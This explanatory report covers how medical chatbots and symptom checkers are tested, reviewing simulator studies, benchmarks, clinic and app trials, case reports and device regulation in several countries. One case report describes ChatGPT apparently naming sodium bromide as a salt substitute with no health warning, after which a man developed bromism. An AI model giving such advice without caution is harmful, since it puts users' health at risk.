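The Oxford simulation used one model and one short prompt. A better simulator might come closer to human results, though research outside medicine gives reasons for doubt. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that models playing users are too predictable, cooperative and well organized. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that more capable models weren't necessarily more realistic simulators. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

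The choice of simulator can change the result too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on retail tasks with simulated users and with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the error. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A test of a medical chatbot with the same bias could miss problems that affect some groups of patients more than others.

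Developers often test medical simulators without comparing them against people's final decisions. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a judging model rated 96.6% of 8,210 medical details as matching the simulated patient's profile. This check is useful for catching invented symptoms, but a simulator that describes its profile perfectly could still explain what is wrong much better than a worried person would.

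*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients' dialogue with that of human actors, partly because privacy rules make real patients' conversations hard to obtain. This is closer to a human standard, but actors who have prepared a case may also describe it more clearly than someone who is ill. *PSI-Bench* (2026) also compares simulated depression patients with a human reference, but it is meant for simulators that train counselors.

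*VeriSim* (2026) tests chatbots on simulated patients designed to communicate badly. With these patients, the diagnostic accuracy of two older medical models fell from 78.4% to 62.8% (Meditron-70B) and from 79.2% to 63.1% (OpenBioLLM-70B). This supports the idea that tests with clear, cooperative patients overstate chatbots' accuracy. But the size of the drop depends on how much confusion the designers add, and although human experts rated the conversations highly for realism, accuracy with real people could still differ.

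### What happens after a good answer

Even a benchmark with a realistic opening message usually leaves out much of what the user does. HealthBench can reward a model for asking how a headache began, but the test ends there, so it doesn't measure whether a user would know the answer or give it.

The grader also reads the whole answer and doesn't have to decide what to do about it. A real user may stop reading at the first reassuring sentence, or recognize only one of the conditions mentioned. Someone who understands that they should go to hospital may still wait because they can't leave a child alone or are afraid of the bill. A higher benchmark score doesn't show that a chatbot has become better at helping people with these problems.

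In the Oxford study, users named a relevant condition only about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. If that ratio stayed the same, even with a chatbot that mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, only about 50% of users would name one, barely more than the control group's 47%. A chatbot that explained its suggestions better might raise the ratio, but a test that scores only the chatbot's replies couldn't measure the improvement.

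### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still worth running because they are cheap and repeatable, and a developer can use them to test a new model before anyone relies on it. They can also cover rare emergencies and many languages. HealthBench includes conversations in 49 languages, and running a separate human trial in each would be slow and expensive.

Benchmark scores are most useful for ruling a model out. If a model misses a heart attack when the message contains every relevant symptom, there is little reason to expect it to help someone who leaves half of them out. A good score doesn't show that a model will help real users, because it may still ask poor questions or make its advice hard to find. A benchmark may also rank the models that pass in the wrong order. Of the three models in the Oxford study, Command R+ came last when tested alone but first in conversations with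 users.

Benchmarks can also show whether an update has made a product worse, if the test stays the same and is set up correctly. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores less than three weeks after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly.

### Better tests before release

One improvement is to let the conversation continue but script what the patient knows. In the headache case, the patient might say that the pain began suddenly, but only if the chatbot asks how it started. Every chatbot would face the same patient, and researchers could see whether a chatbot that answered wrongly had failed to ask the question or had misused the reply.

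Existing patient simulators contain parts of this design. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) checks whether a simulated patient answers a useful question fully, says more than the question requires, or reveals information when the question was too vague to warrant it. When a simulator volunteers too much, the test misses cases where the chatbot failed to ask for information it needed.

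The source of the cases also matters. *AutoMedic* (2025) builds virtual patients from exam questions, and more than 70% of the MedQA questions it examined included details such as how long symptoms had lasted and the patient's medical history. This detail makes exam questions convenient, but the simulated patient then has to withhold facts or get them wrong, as a real person might.

Scripted patients would test a chatbot's questions better than its explanations, because only real users can misunderstand a reply or ignore it. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend systematic testing with diverse human users before companies release these tools. The Oxford trial, which had a control group, is a workable design for such tests.

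The cost of recruiting participants is unlikely to be the main obstacle to human trials for a large AI company. The Oxford participants received about £2,900 in total, and data collection took less than eight weeks. Staff, doctors and ethical review cost more. A company couldn't repeat the trial after every small update, but it could screen each version with benchmarks and scripted conversations, and run a human trial when the model or the way it gives advice changes substantially.

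Written scenarios are a sensible place to start testing chatbots because a wrong answer can't hurt anyone. Bean and colleagues suggest that researchers move to increasingly realistic conditions once chatbots succeed with the scenarios.

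## What happens when the patients are real?

In the first clinic study of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, patients described their own symptoms rather than a written case. The chatbot's top suggestion matched the final diagnosis for 55 of 98 patients (56%). All of the patients had already booked a doctor's appointment, so the study can't show whether AMIE helps people decide how urgently to seek care.

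### AMIE at a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) studied patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. Their paper, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *The Lancet* in October.

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, without extra medical training. It keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses both to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarizes the patient's account and asks for corrections. It then presents possible diagnoses as topics to raise with the doctor. This design addresses the problem of incomplete messages seen in the Oxford trial.

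Patients chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before their appointments, and their doctors received the transcript and a summary. Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's medical record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

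These figures may be a little too high, because many of the patients' doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis. In 57% of the 44 surveys returned by doctors who had read the material, the doctor thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did during the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis depended on clinical judgment that AMIE could have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases than in the 46 with a test result, though chance could explain the difference.

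Other doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which. They found no clear difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the plans from the patients' own doctors as more practical and cost-effective. Those doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient, look up the medical record and read what AMIE had already found out.

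### No safety stops, but a few corrections

A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisors had instructions to stop a chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- serious emotional distress caused by the chatbot
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The supervising doctors never stopped a chat, but the preprint reports that they stepped in three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

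The first two remarks concerned emergencies, when a person alone at home would most need help. The study could hardly test AMIE on emergencies because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Even among the low-risk patients who remained, zero stops in 100 completed conversations is statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3.6%.

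The Hits Radio headline *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* is therefore too general. The evidence of safety applies to a chatbot used while a doctor watches, by patients who will see another doctor within days. The patients also knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful. They needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients.

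Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, but the study had no control group, so it can't show that AMIE improved anything. Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication on Google's blog under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, which goes beyond what this design can establish. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

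### SymptomAI and the Fitbit users

Google's other large study, *SymptomAI* (May 2026), is the randomized trial of five chatbot versions among Fitbit users. Participants were at home, unsupervised and often without an appointment. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The app then asked whether a health professional had given them a diagnosis, and asked again two weeks later if they hadn't yet seen one. Only 1,228 of them (9%) gave a usable answer. These self-reported diagnoses served as the reference answers, and nobody checked them against medical records.

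The five versions used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions about how to interview the user. Doctors reviewed 517 of the conversations and judged whether the reported diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions.

| Interview strategy | What the chatbot did | Correct condition in top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Let the user lead, as in an ordinary chat | Lower than the other four |
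| Fixed questions | Asked a set list about onset, location, severity and so on | 77.5% (with flexible questions) |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same ground but skipped irrelevant questions | 77.5% (with fixed questions) |
| Own questions, running list | Chose its own questions and updated its suggestions every turn | 72.1% (with final list) |
| Own questions, final list | Chose its own questions and gave suggestions only at the end | 72.1% (with running list) |

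All four interviewing strategies clearly beat the baseline. Their reported average advantage was 27.57%, which implies a baseline of roughly 47% if the figure is in percentage points, or roughly 59% if it is a relative gain. The difference between the standard questions and the chatbot's own could be due to chance. So whether a chatbot asks for more information seems to matter a good deal, and much more than who wrote the questions.

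The gain may be overstated for two reasons. First, some baseline conversations didn't naturally produce a list of diagnoses, and counting any of these as misses would exaggerate the benefit of asking questions. Second, the accuracy figures cover only people who finished a conversation and later reported a diagnosis. If a long interview drove away people who give short or vague answers, it would look more accurate because of who remained, even though people were originally assigned at random.

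For each case, two of the doctors also read the transcript with the chatbot's suggestions removed and wrote their own lists of diagnoses, and a third ranked all three lists without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's list came first more than half the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. When only the chatbot or only the doctor had listed the reported diagnosis, the chatbot was the one that had listed it about 72% of the time. This is good evidence that the model interprets transcripts well, but weaker evidence that it diagnoses patients better than a doctor would, because the doctors couldn't ask any questions of their own.

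### Why accuracy fell outside the test set

To score all 1,228 cases, the researchers used another model as the judge. It found the reported diagnosis first on the list in 43.2% of cases and in the top five in 72.6%. It was also somewhat more generous than the doctors when the two disagreed. Among 1,509 people from a general survey panel, who had described a past illness in a questionnaire, the top-five figure was 77.7%. (The paper's main text swaps the two top-five figures, but its breakdown by type of illness adds up to 72.6% for the Fitbit users.)

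Gemini scored 91.5% on a set of 50 vignettes written for testing symptom checkers, about 19 points higher than with the Fitbit users. The comparison is rough because the illnesses differed, but part of the gap may come from users giving too little information. In one of the published conversations, a user typed "Fatigue", and the chatbot asked how long it had lasted, how bad it was and whether there were other symptoms. The user replied "Headache" and later added that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The user reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune condition of the thyroid, but the reviewing doctor thought the conversation contained too little information to support it.

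The chatbot in this example asked questions, so telling a chatbot to ask them doesn't fully solve the problem. A more capable model may not solve it either. When the researchers gave the same transcripts to newer Gemini models, accuracy improved only slightly, although those models might have conducted better interviews of their own.

Other users had already received their diagnosis when they opened the app, which may have made the task too easy. Someone who knows they have a sinus infection may describe it in the words their doctor used. The study also didn't measure whether anyone chose the right triage level afterwards.

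### Symptom checkers in the emergency department

Earlier studies with real patients were much smaller. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD Symptom Checkers, ChatGPT, and Physicians* (Fraser et al., 2023) used data from 40 people who had entered their symptoms into Ada while waiting in an emergency department. A research assistant typed the same information into WebMD and two versions of ChatGPT, and three emergency physicians reviewed it without seeing the patients. The diagnosis columns compare each answer with the emergency department's own diagnosis for 30 patients. The last column shows how often the triage advice for 37 patients was unsafe, judged against the physicians' recommendations.

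| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top three | Unsafe triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 30% | 63% | 14% |
| WebMD | 40% | 57% | 19% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 40% | 63% | 41% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| Physicians, average | 47% | 69% | – |

With 30 patients, one case changes a tool's diagnostic score by more than three percentage points, so the scores can't be used to rank the tools. Chance alone wouldn't easily produce the gap in unsafe triage between GPT-3.5 and Ada, but both ChatGPT models are now obsolete.

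The physicians, working only from what patients had typed, put the right diagnosis in their top three about 69% of the time, not far above the best tools. Part of the limit on accuracy therefore comes from the lack of an examination and tests. ChatGPT had an advantage that it wouldn't have at home, because the patients had been answering Ada's questions.

### Weeks of illness

Most of these studies score one conversation, but people ask again as their illness changes. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China to keep a diary for four weeks. Their conditions ranged from a perforated eardrum to breast cancer. Of 587 entries about a consultation, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician.

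Those counts probably overstate ordinary use, so the diaries are more useful for learning what people asked than how often. Participants earned $1.50 a day, but only for days when they had a consultation, and asking a chatbot is the easiest way to have one. The group was also mostly young, female and university-educated.

Before seeing a doctor, patients asked chatbots what the problem might be and whether it was serious. Fourteen of the 25 used a chatbot to choose a hospital or department, and 18 said a chatbot helped them describe their symptoms accurately. After a visit, patients asked how to follow the doctor's instructions. A woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy consulted a chatbot every day, partly to learn which symptoms were normal and which needed care.

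She had to decide again each day how urgently she needed care. That is hard for a chatbot that doesn't remember the previous conversation to help with, because getting worse overnight can itself be the warning sign. One patient with a knee problem complained that the chatbot forgot what she had asked the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice. Another was told by a chatbot that harmless changes last a day or two, while worrying ones last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. She concluded that hers were harmless. The researchers had decided not to correct any advice, and we can't tell from her diary whether she was right.

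The people Ding and Wang interviewed described similar habits. Several who had been anxious after searching the web said a chatbot calmed them, while others who tended to put off seeing a doctor said it persuaded them to go. Many hid their chatbot use from the doctor and presented the chatbot's suggestions as their own, because they feared the doctor would feel distrusted. Doctors generally responded constructively to those who mentioned it.

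Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people. Those who thought more highly of the chatbot's explanations also tended to say that it helped them judge their symptoms sensibly. But respondents were assessing their own judgment, and laypeople are often certain about wrong answers. The survey was also limited to people who had seen a health professional in the past six months, and Cao's team recruited patients who expected several medical visits. Someone who never saw a doctor because a chatbot wrongly reassured them would be missing from the survey and unlikely to appear in the diaries.

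### Reports of harm and benefit

The best-known published case of harm concerns diet rather than diagnosis. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. After reading about the harms of table salt and consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced it in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and he had both. He recovered with treatment.

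His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. It is plausible that he received similar advice, but nobody can tell what he asked or whether he ignored a caution. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about cleaning products, and a follow-up question about why he wanted to know might have prevented the poisoning.

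The accounts of benefit are also hard to judge. One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had a painful flare-up of gum disease at night and learned from a chatbot that rinsing out the infected area might be an option. The next day the dentist recommended pulling the tooth, but agreed to try rinsing first when the patient asked. The patient avoided an extraction they dreaded, at least for the time being, but Ding and Wang don't report whether the tooth survived.

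In another case, a chatbot suggested that a woman's radiating pain could be shingles. Her doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second doctor later agreed that shingles can cause such pain, and the examination found no breast disease. The woman lost some trust in the first doctor, but it was sensible to check for a more serious cause, and a chatbot that discouraged the examination could have harmed a different patient.

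The same advice can be both a harm and a benefit. In Cao's study, the woman with the perforated eardrum wrote that a chatbot had frightened her by saying an ear infection could affect the nerves of the head, and that this was why she went straight to hospital, where she needed to be.

### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Case reports prove that a kind of harm is possible, and they can show how it came about. They can't show how common it is, or whether people would have been safer without a chatbot. That would require four numbers:

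$$\text{excess harm} = \frac{\text{people harmed, chatbot}}{\text{illnesses, chatbot}} - \frac{\text{people harmed, no chatbot}}{\text{illnesses, no chatbot}}$$

Published cases make up a small and unrepresentative part of the first number. A case reaches a journal only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor learns about the chatbot, and someone finds the case unusual enough to write up. Bromide poisoning is easily unusual enough, but waiting an extra day with appendicitis probably isn't, even if such delays are far more common.

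So many people ask chatbots about health that a handful of published cases can't show how often users come to serious harm. If one in a million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week did, that would be about 300 people every week, but the published cases would also be consistent with a much lower or higher rate. Stories of benefit don't show how often people benefit either, since those who got ordinary advice for a cold have little reason to tell anyone.

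A better study would recruit people while they are well, as Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues propose for symptom checkers, and follow every new illness, including those that never lead to a doctor. It would randomly assign people to use a chatbot or their usual sources, and compare the two groups. Researchers would then need to check medical records and call everyone who did not see a doctor.

Such a study would have to be large because serious harm is rare. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous delay occurs in 1 in 1,000 illnesses without a chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with one. Researchers would need about 23,500 illnesses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. The AMIE study had 98 patients and was not meant to detect rare harms. But SymptomAI enrolled about 40,000 people through an app without paying them, so recruitment on this scale looks feasible for a large company.

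A cheaper method is to start with patients who have already come to harm. Hospitals could ask patients who arrived late with a heart attack or appendicitis what they had consulted beforehand, and compare their answers with those of similar patients who came promptly. Memories are unreliable, so researchers would do better to ask for the saved conversations. They would also have to make it easy for patients to admit to using a chatbot, since many of Ding and Wang's interviewees had kept it from their doctors.

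## When is a symptom checker or chatbot regulated as a medical device?

Regulators generally treat a symptom checker or chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease. Device law might therefore cover only one of two programs that give the same advice about chest pain.

Lawyers call this test "intended purpose", or "intended use" in the United States. Under EU law, it means the use the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in its clinical evaluation, the file of evidence that the product works. The definition appears in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the EU's member states.

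Under device law, a product's maker has to meet safety requirements and support its medical claims with evidence only if the product is a medical device. This is true however many people rely on the product for medical advice.

### One symptom, three products

A symptom checker sold for diagnosis meets the basic definition of a medical device in the United States, the EU and the UK. An example is a checker that is advertised with the words "Find out what is causing your symptoms" and lists a heart attack among the likely causes when a user enters chest pain. It would still meet the definition if a line at the bottom of the screen told people to see a doctor.

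Suppose the user describes the same pain to a general chatbot, which its maker sells for writing, programming and answering questions. The chatbot may ask the same questions as the checker and give the same advice. On a narrow reading of the law, it probably isn't a medical device if the maker never offered it for diagnosis, just as a telephone isn't one when somebody uses it to describe chest pain to a nurse. On a broader reading, what the maker knows and does is also evidence of its intentions. The maker may know that millions of people ask about symptoms, and it may train the model to answer them well.

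ChatGPT Health falls between these two cases. OpenAI sells it specifically for health and promotes it for understanding test results and preparing for appointments, but also states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Whether it is a medical device depends largely on how much weight a regulator gives that statement.

### The US definition

In US law, a device is a machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this law and can consider more than a maker's advertising when deciding what a product is intended for.

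In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that ChatGPT Health meets the definition of a medical device despite its disclaimer. They point out that the FDA can consider any relevant evidence of intent, including a product's design and what the maker knows about how customers use it. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor. Martin and Peile regard any lack of safeguards against this as a deliberate design feature, and so as evidence of OpenAI's intent.

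People will almost certainly use the product this way, but failing to block a use is not enough to show that the company intended it. Search engine owners also know that people look up symptoms such as a lingering cough, and they allow it. By that standard, search engines would be medical devices too.

There is better evidence against OpenAI. The company gave the product a medical name and lets people connect their health records to it. When researchers tested its triage advice, OpenAI replied that in normal use patients answer follow-up questions, which sounds as if it is describing a tool that assesses symptoms. A regulator could reasonably treat such statements as evidence of intended use, although OpenAI could answer that helping someone decide when to see a doctor is not diagnosis.

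The FDA can regulate a device function in a product even if most of the product's other functions are harmless. For example, if ChatGPT Health's symptom advice counted as a device function, the FDA could regulate it even though other parts of the product only help people prepare questions for their doctor.

### Why the US exemption covers doctors' software

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps people make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. To qualify, software has to meet all four conditions explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

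- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional check the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software for the public fails the third condition, however accurate it is. The FDA says that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A program that turns symptoms and lab results into a list of possible diagnoses can be exempt if a doctor reads the list, but not if the patient does.

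The fourth condition may explain why Congress drew the line there. A doctor who reads "gallstones or indigestion" can compare the suggestion with what they know and reject it, but most patients can't. Participants in the Oxford study struggled to tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones.

The exemption also excludes some software that doctors use. Software that uses test results to identify a possible heart attack remains a device, because the doctor may not have time to check how it reached that result.

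### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

A symptom checker for the public is legally a device in the United States, but its maker may never have to show the FDA how accurate it is. Under a policy it calls enforcement discretion, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some products it considers lower-risk.

The FDA gives 19 examples of such software, and two are ordinary symptom checkers. One uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. The other takes the user through a questionnaire and recommends a type of health care facility.

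Symptom checkers missed enough emergencies in audits to give some reason to doubt that they are low-risk. But nobody knows how often their advice harms people, so the FDA's judgment may still be right for most users.

A chatbot asked about chest pain does roughly what both examples describe, but with free text instead of a checklist or fixed questionnaire. The FDA's list isn't exhaustive, so the agency could treat the chatbot the same way. Or it could decide that a program that can discuss any illness and interpret someone's medical records poses more risk than a checklist.

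Chatbots also suggest treatments. In *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply*, the FDA says its enforcement discretion generally covers software that helps people manage their conditions without suggesting specific treatments. A chatbot that recommends painkillers, as GPT-4o did in the Oxford trial, would therefore fit this policy less well than a symptom checker that only says where to seek care.

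### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support on January 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, and replaced that version on January 29. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But lawyers at Covington, a US law firm, concluded in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision kept many existing policies and wasn't a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

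The main relaxation applies to software for professionals. The FDA now won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, as long as only one is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could suggest a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

The FDA kept its existing policies on software for patients and promised to add examples as these products develop. It doesn't appear to have published a position on general health chatbots since then. In May, Martin and Peile still described the agency as leaving these chatbots unregulated.

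The guidance isn't binding, so future FDA leaders could interpret the same statute more strictly without a new law from Congress. A company that relies on enforcement discretion has no permanent exemption.

### The EU's risk classes

In the EU, software that combines medical knowledge with a patient's own data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, according to MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025). This applies whether the recommendation goes to a professional or another user. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no general exemption for simple symptom checkers, and its Rule 11 determines the software's risk class.

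| Class | When Rule 11 applies it | Who assesses the product before sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Software not covered by the other classes | Usually the maker alone |
| IIa | Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | An independent body |
| IIb | The same, if such a decision may cause serious harm to health or lead to surgery | An independent body |
| III | The same, if such a decision may cause death or irreversible harm | An independent body |

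A symptom checker that suggests diagnoses should be in class IIa at least. Read literally, the rule could put almost any general checker in class III, since bad advice about a heart attack may cause death. The MDCG reads the rule less strictly and reserves the higher classes for software whose errors are reasonably likely to cause such harm. It also refers makers to an international framework based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's information contributes to the decision.

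That framework is hard to apply to a symptom checker, because the same product handles both colds and strokes, and nobody knows which one a user has until after the assessment. Ada, the checker that improved people's triage in the Berlin trial, is a class IIa device in the EU, so an independent body has assessed it, but users can't tell from the class how often Ada's triage advice is right.

A product built on a language model can also get approval. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, Prof. Valmed was the first to do so in the EU, as a class IIb device in 2025. It helps clinicians make decisions by searching a selected database of medical guidelines and published research, so its maker had a much narrower product to assess than a chatbot that will discuss any symptom with anyone.

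### Searching for information and analyzing a patient

For a general chatbot in the EU, the difficult question is whether it is a medical device at all, which must be settled before choosing its class. The MDCG's 2019 guidance excludes software that only stores or transmits data, or retrieves records in a "simple search". It also excludes software that doesn't act for the benefit of an individual patient, such as a medical atlas or a collection of scientific papers.

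An ordinary search engine fits the idea of simple search fairly well. A chatbot that answers "I'm 58 and my chest hurts when I climb stairs" does more than search, because it interprets one person's symptoms. But it is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so how the maker describes a general chatbot may determine whether it counts as one.

The revision that the European Commission announced in June 2025 narrows the exception for searching. A search that uses natural-language processing (software analysis of ordinary human language) no longer counts as "simple" if it contributes to a medical purpose. This could matter for AI-written search summaries, but only if they have a medical purpose.

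The MDCG also emphasizes that the risk of harm doesn't determine whether software is a device. Risk matters only afterwards, when the maker chooses a class. So a little-used checker advertised for diagnosing colds can face stricter rules than a chatbot that advises millions of people about chest pain. The guidance isn't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

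OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of its initial release of ChatGPT Health. Device law and Europe's strict rules on health data may both have contributed to that decision. The Sydney researchers who tried to repeat the Mount Sinai test couldn't get access in Australia either. People in all these places could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms.

### The AI Act and the plan to revise device law

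The EU's AI Act adds further duties for software it classifies as high-risk, which generally includes AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Most AI-based checkers in class IIa or above would fall into this group. A checker that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under the act.

The act also lists some uses that are high-risk in their own right, including emergency patient triage. The same entry covers emergency calls and ambulance dispatch, so it seems aimed mainly at emergency services and hospitals. It is less clear whether the entry covers an app that tells someone at home to call an ambulance.

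Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These requirements partly overlap with device law. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

These rules may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation to loosen Rule 11, which would let more software stay in the lower risk classes. The proposal would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the changes.

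The Commission argues that the rules should be simpler because two overlapping sets of requirements take up makers' time and money without necessarily making patients safer. But a lower risk class could also mean that no independent body examines a checker before people use it.

### Triage without a diagnosis in the UK

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has guidance specifically on symptom checkers. An appendix to *Medical device stand-alone software including apps* gives examples of what may and may not be a device.

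| May be a device | Unlikely to be a device |
| --- | --- |
| Lists only some of the conditions that match the symptoms | Lists every matching condition in an order unrelated to likelihood, such as alphabetical |
| Shows how likely a match is | Gives only reference information about conditions |
| Recommends treatment, such as first aid | Only directs the user to suitable care, such as a GP or an emergency department |
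| Lets users filter conditions by severity or probability | – |

Under these distinctions, a company could take its checker outside the device rules by replacing a ranked list of five likely conditions with an alphabetical list of 50, even though the longer list would be less useful and perhaps more frightening.

The rules on triage are more worrying. A tool that only directs users to a GP or the emergency department is unlikely to count as a medical device. Removing the diagnoses from a symptom checker could therefore exempt its maker from device law, even though the checker could still give wrong triage advice, the most dangerous kind of error.

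A symptom checker that qualifies as a medical device is normally in class I. It is in class IIa if it "allows direct diagnosis", and a tool for laypeople may meet that condition just by giving an indicative diagnosis. A checker that tells people which conditions they probably have could therefore be in class IIa.

### Do disclaimers and cautious wording help?

In February 2026 the MHRA brought together regulators, companies, clinicians and patient representatives to discuss how these rules apply to language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not official policy.

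Participants thought a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough to keep a product outside the device rules. They wanted regulators to look at what the product does and the risks it creates. This would be a big change from a test that starts with the maker's description.

They also thought wording mattered, because "You have this disease" is medical advice, whereas "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user. That is a weak distinction for chatbots, which often say "may" or "could". It also fits poorly with the MHRA's guidance, under which an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson. "This may be muscle strain" would probably influence someone with chest pain almost as much as "this is muscle strain".

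One of the workshop's test cases was Nu, a health coach that the British company Numan built on a language model. Numan offers it as a wellness product and plans to add explanations of users' blood test results. Participants thought Nu would approach the boundary of medical device regulation once it interpreted an individual's medical data to help diagnose or manage a condition. By that standard, ChatGPT Health would also be close to the boundary, because it is advertised as able to interpret users' test results.

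The discussion also showed how regulation could push people toward less regulated tools. If safeguards stop an approved device from answering questions outside its tested purpose, users may switch to a general chatbot that answers them. Participants recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice but had no power to enforce this.

### The UK's 2026 reforms

In September 2026 an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended a clearer definition of when software is a device and a better system of risk classes, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Many AI products are currently in class I because their makers declared them so, and regulators therefore know little about their risks. The commission thought some of these products might need outside review before people use them.

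It also proposed authorizing new AI models in stages, which the official press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A model would first be used under close supervision, and its maker would have to show that it was safe in practice before it received fuller authorization. Other recommendations include continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information about each device, and fines for makers that break the rules.

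Staged release would partly suit self-diagnosis chatbots, because tests on written cases have predicted little about how people use them. But supervision is harder at home than in a clinic. In the AMIE study in Boston, a doctor watched every conversation, which no company could afford for millions of users.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting them commits the government to a direction but doesn't by itself change the law. A clearer definition could bring triage-only tools or general chatbots under device rules, or confirm that the rules don't cover them.

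### Australia since 2020

Australia did not effectively regulate symptom checkers when Hill and colleagues audited them in 2020. New rules that took effect in February 2021 classify diagnostic software by how dangerous the disease is and who receives the result.

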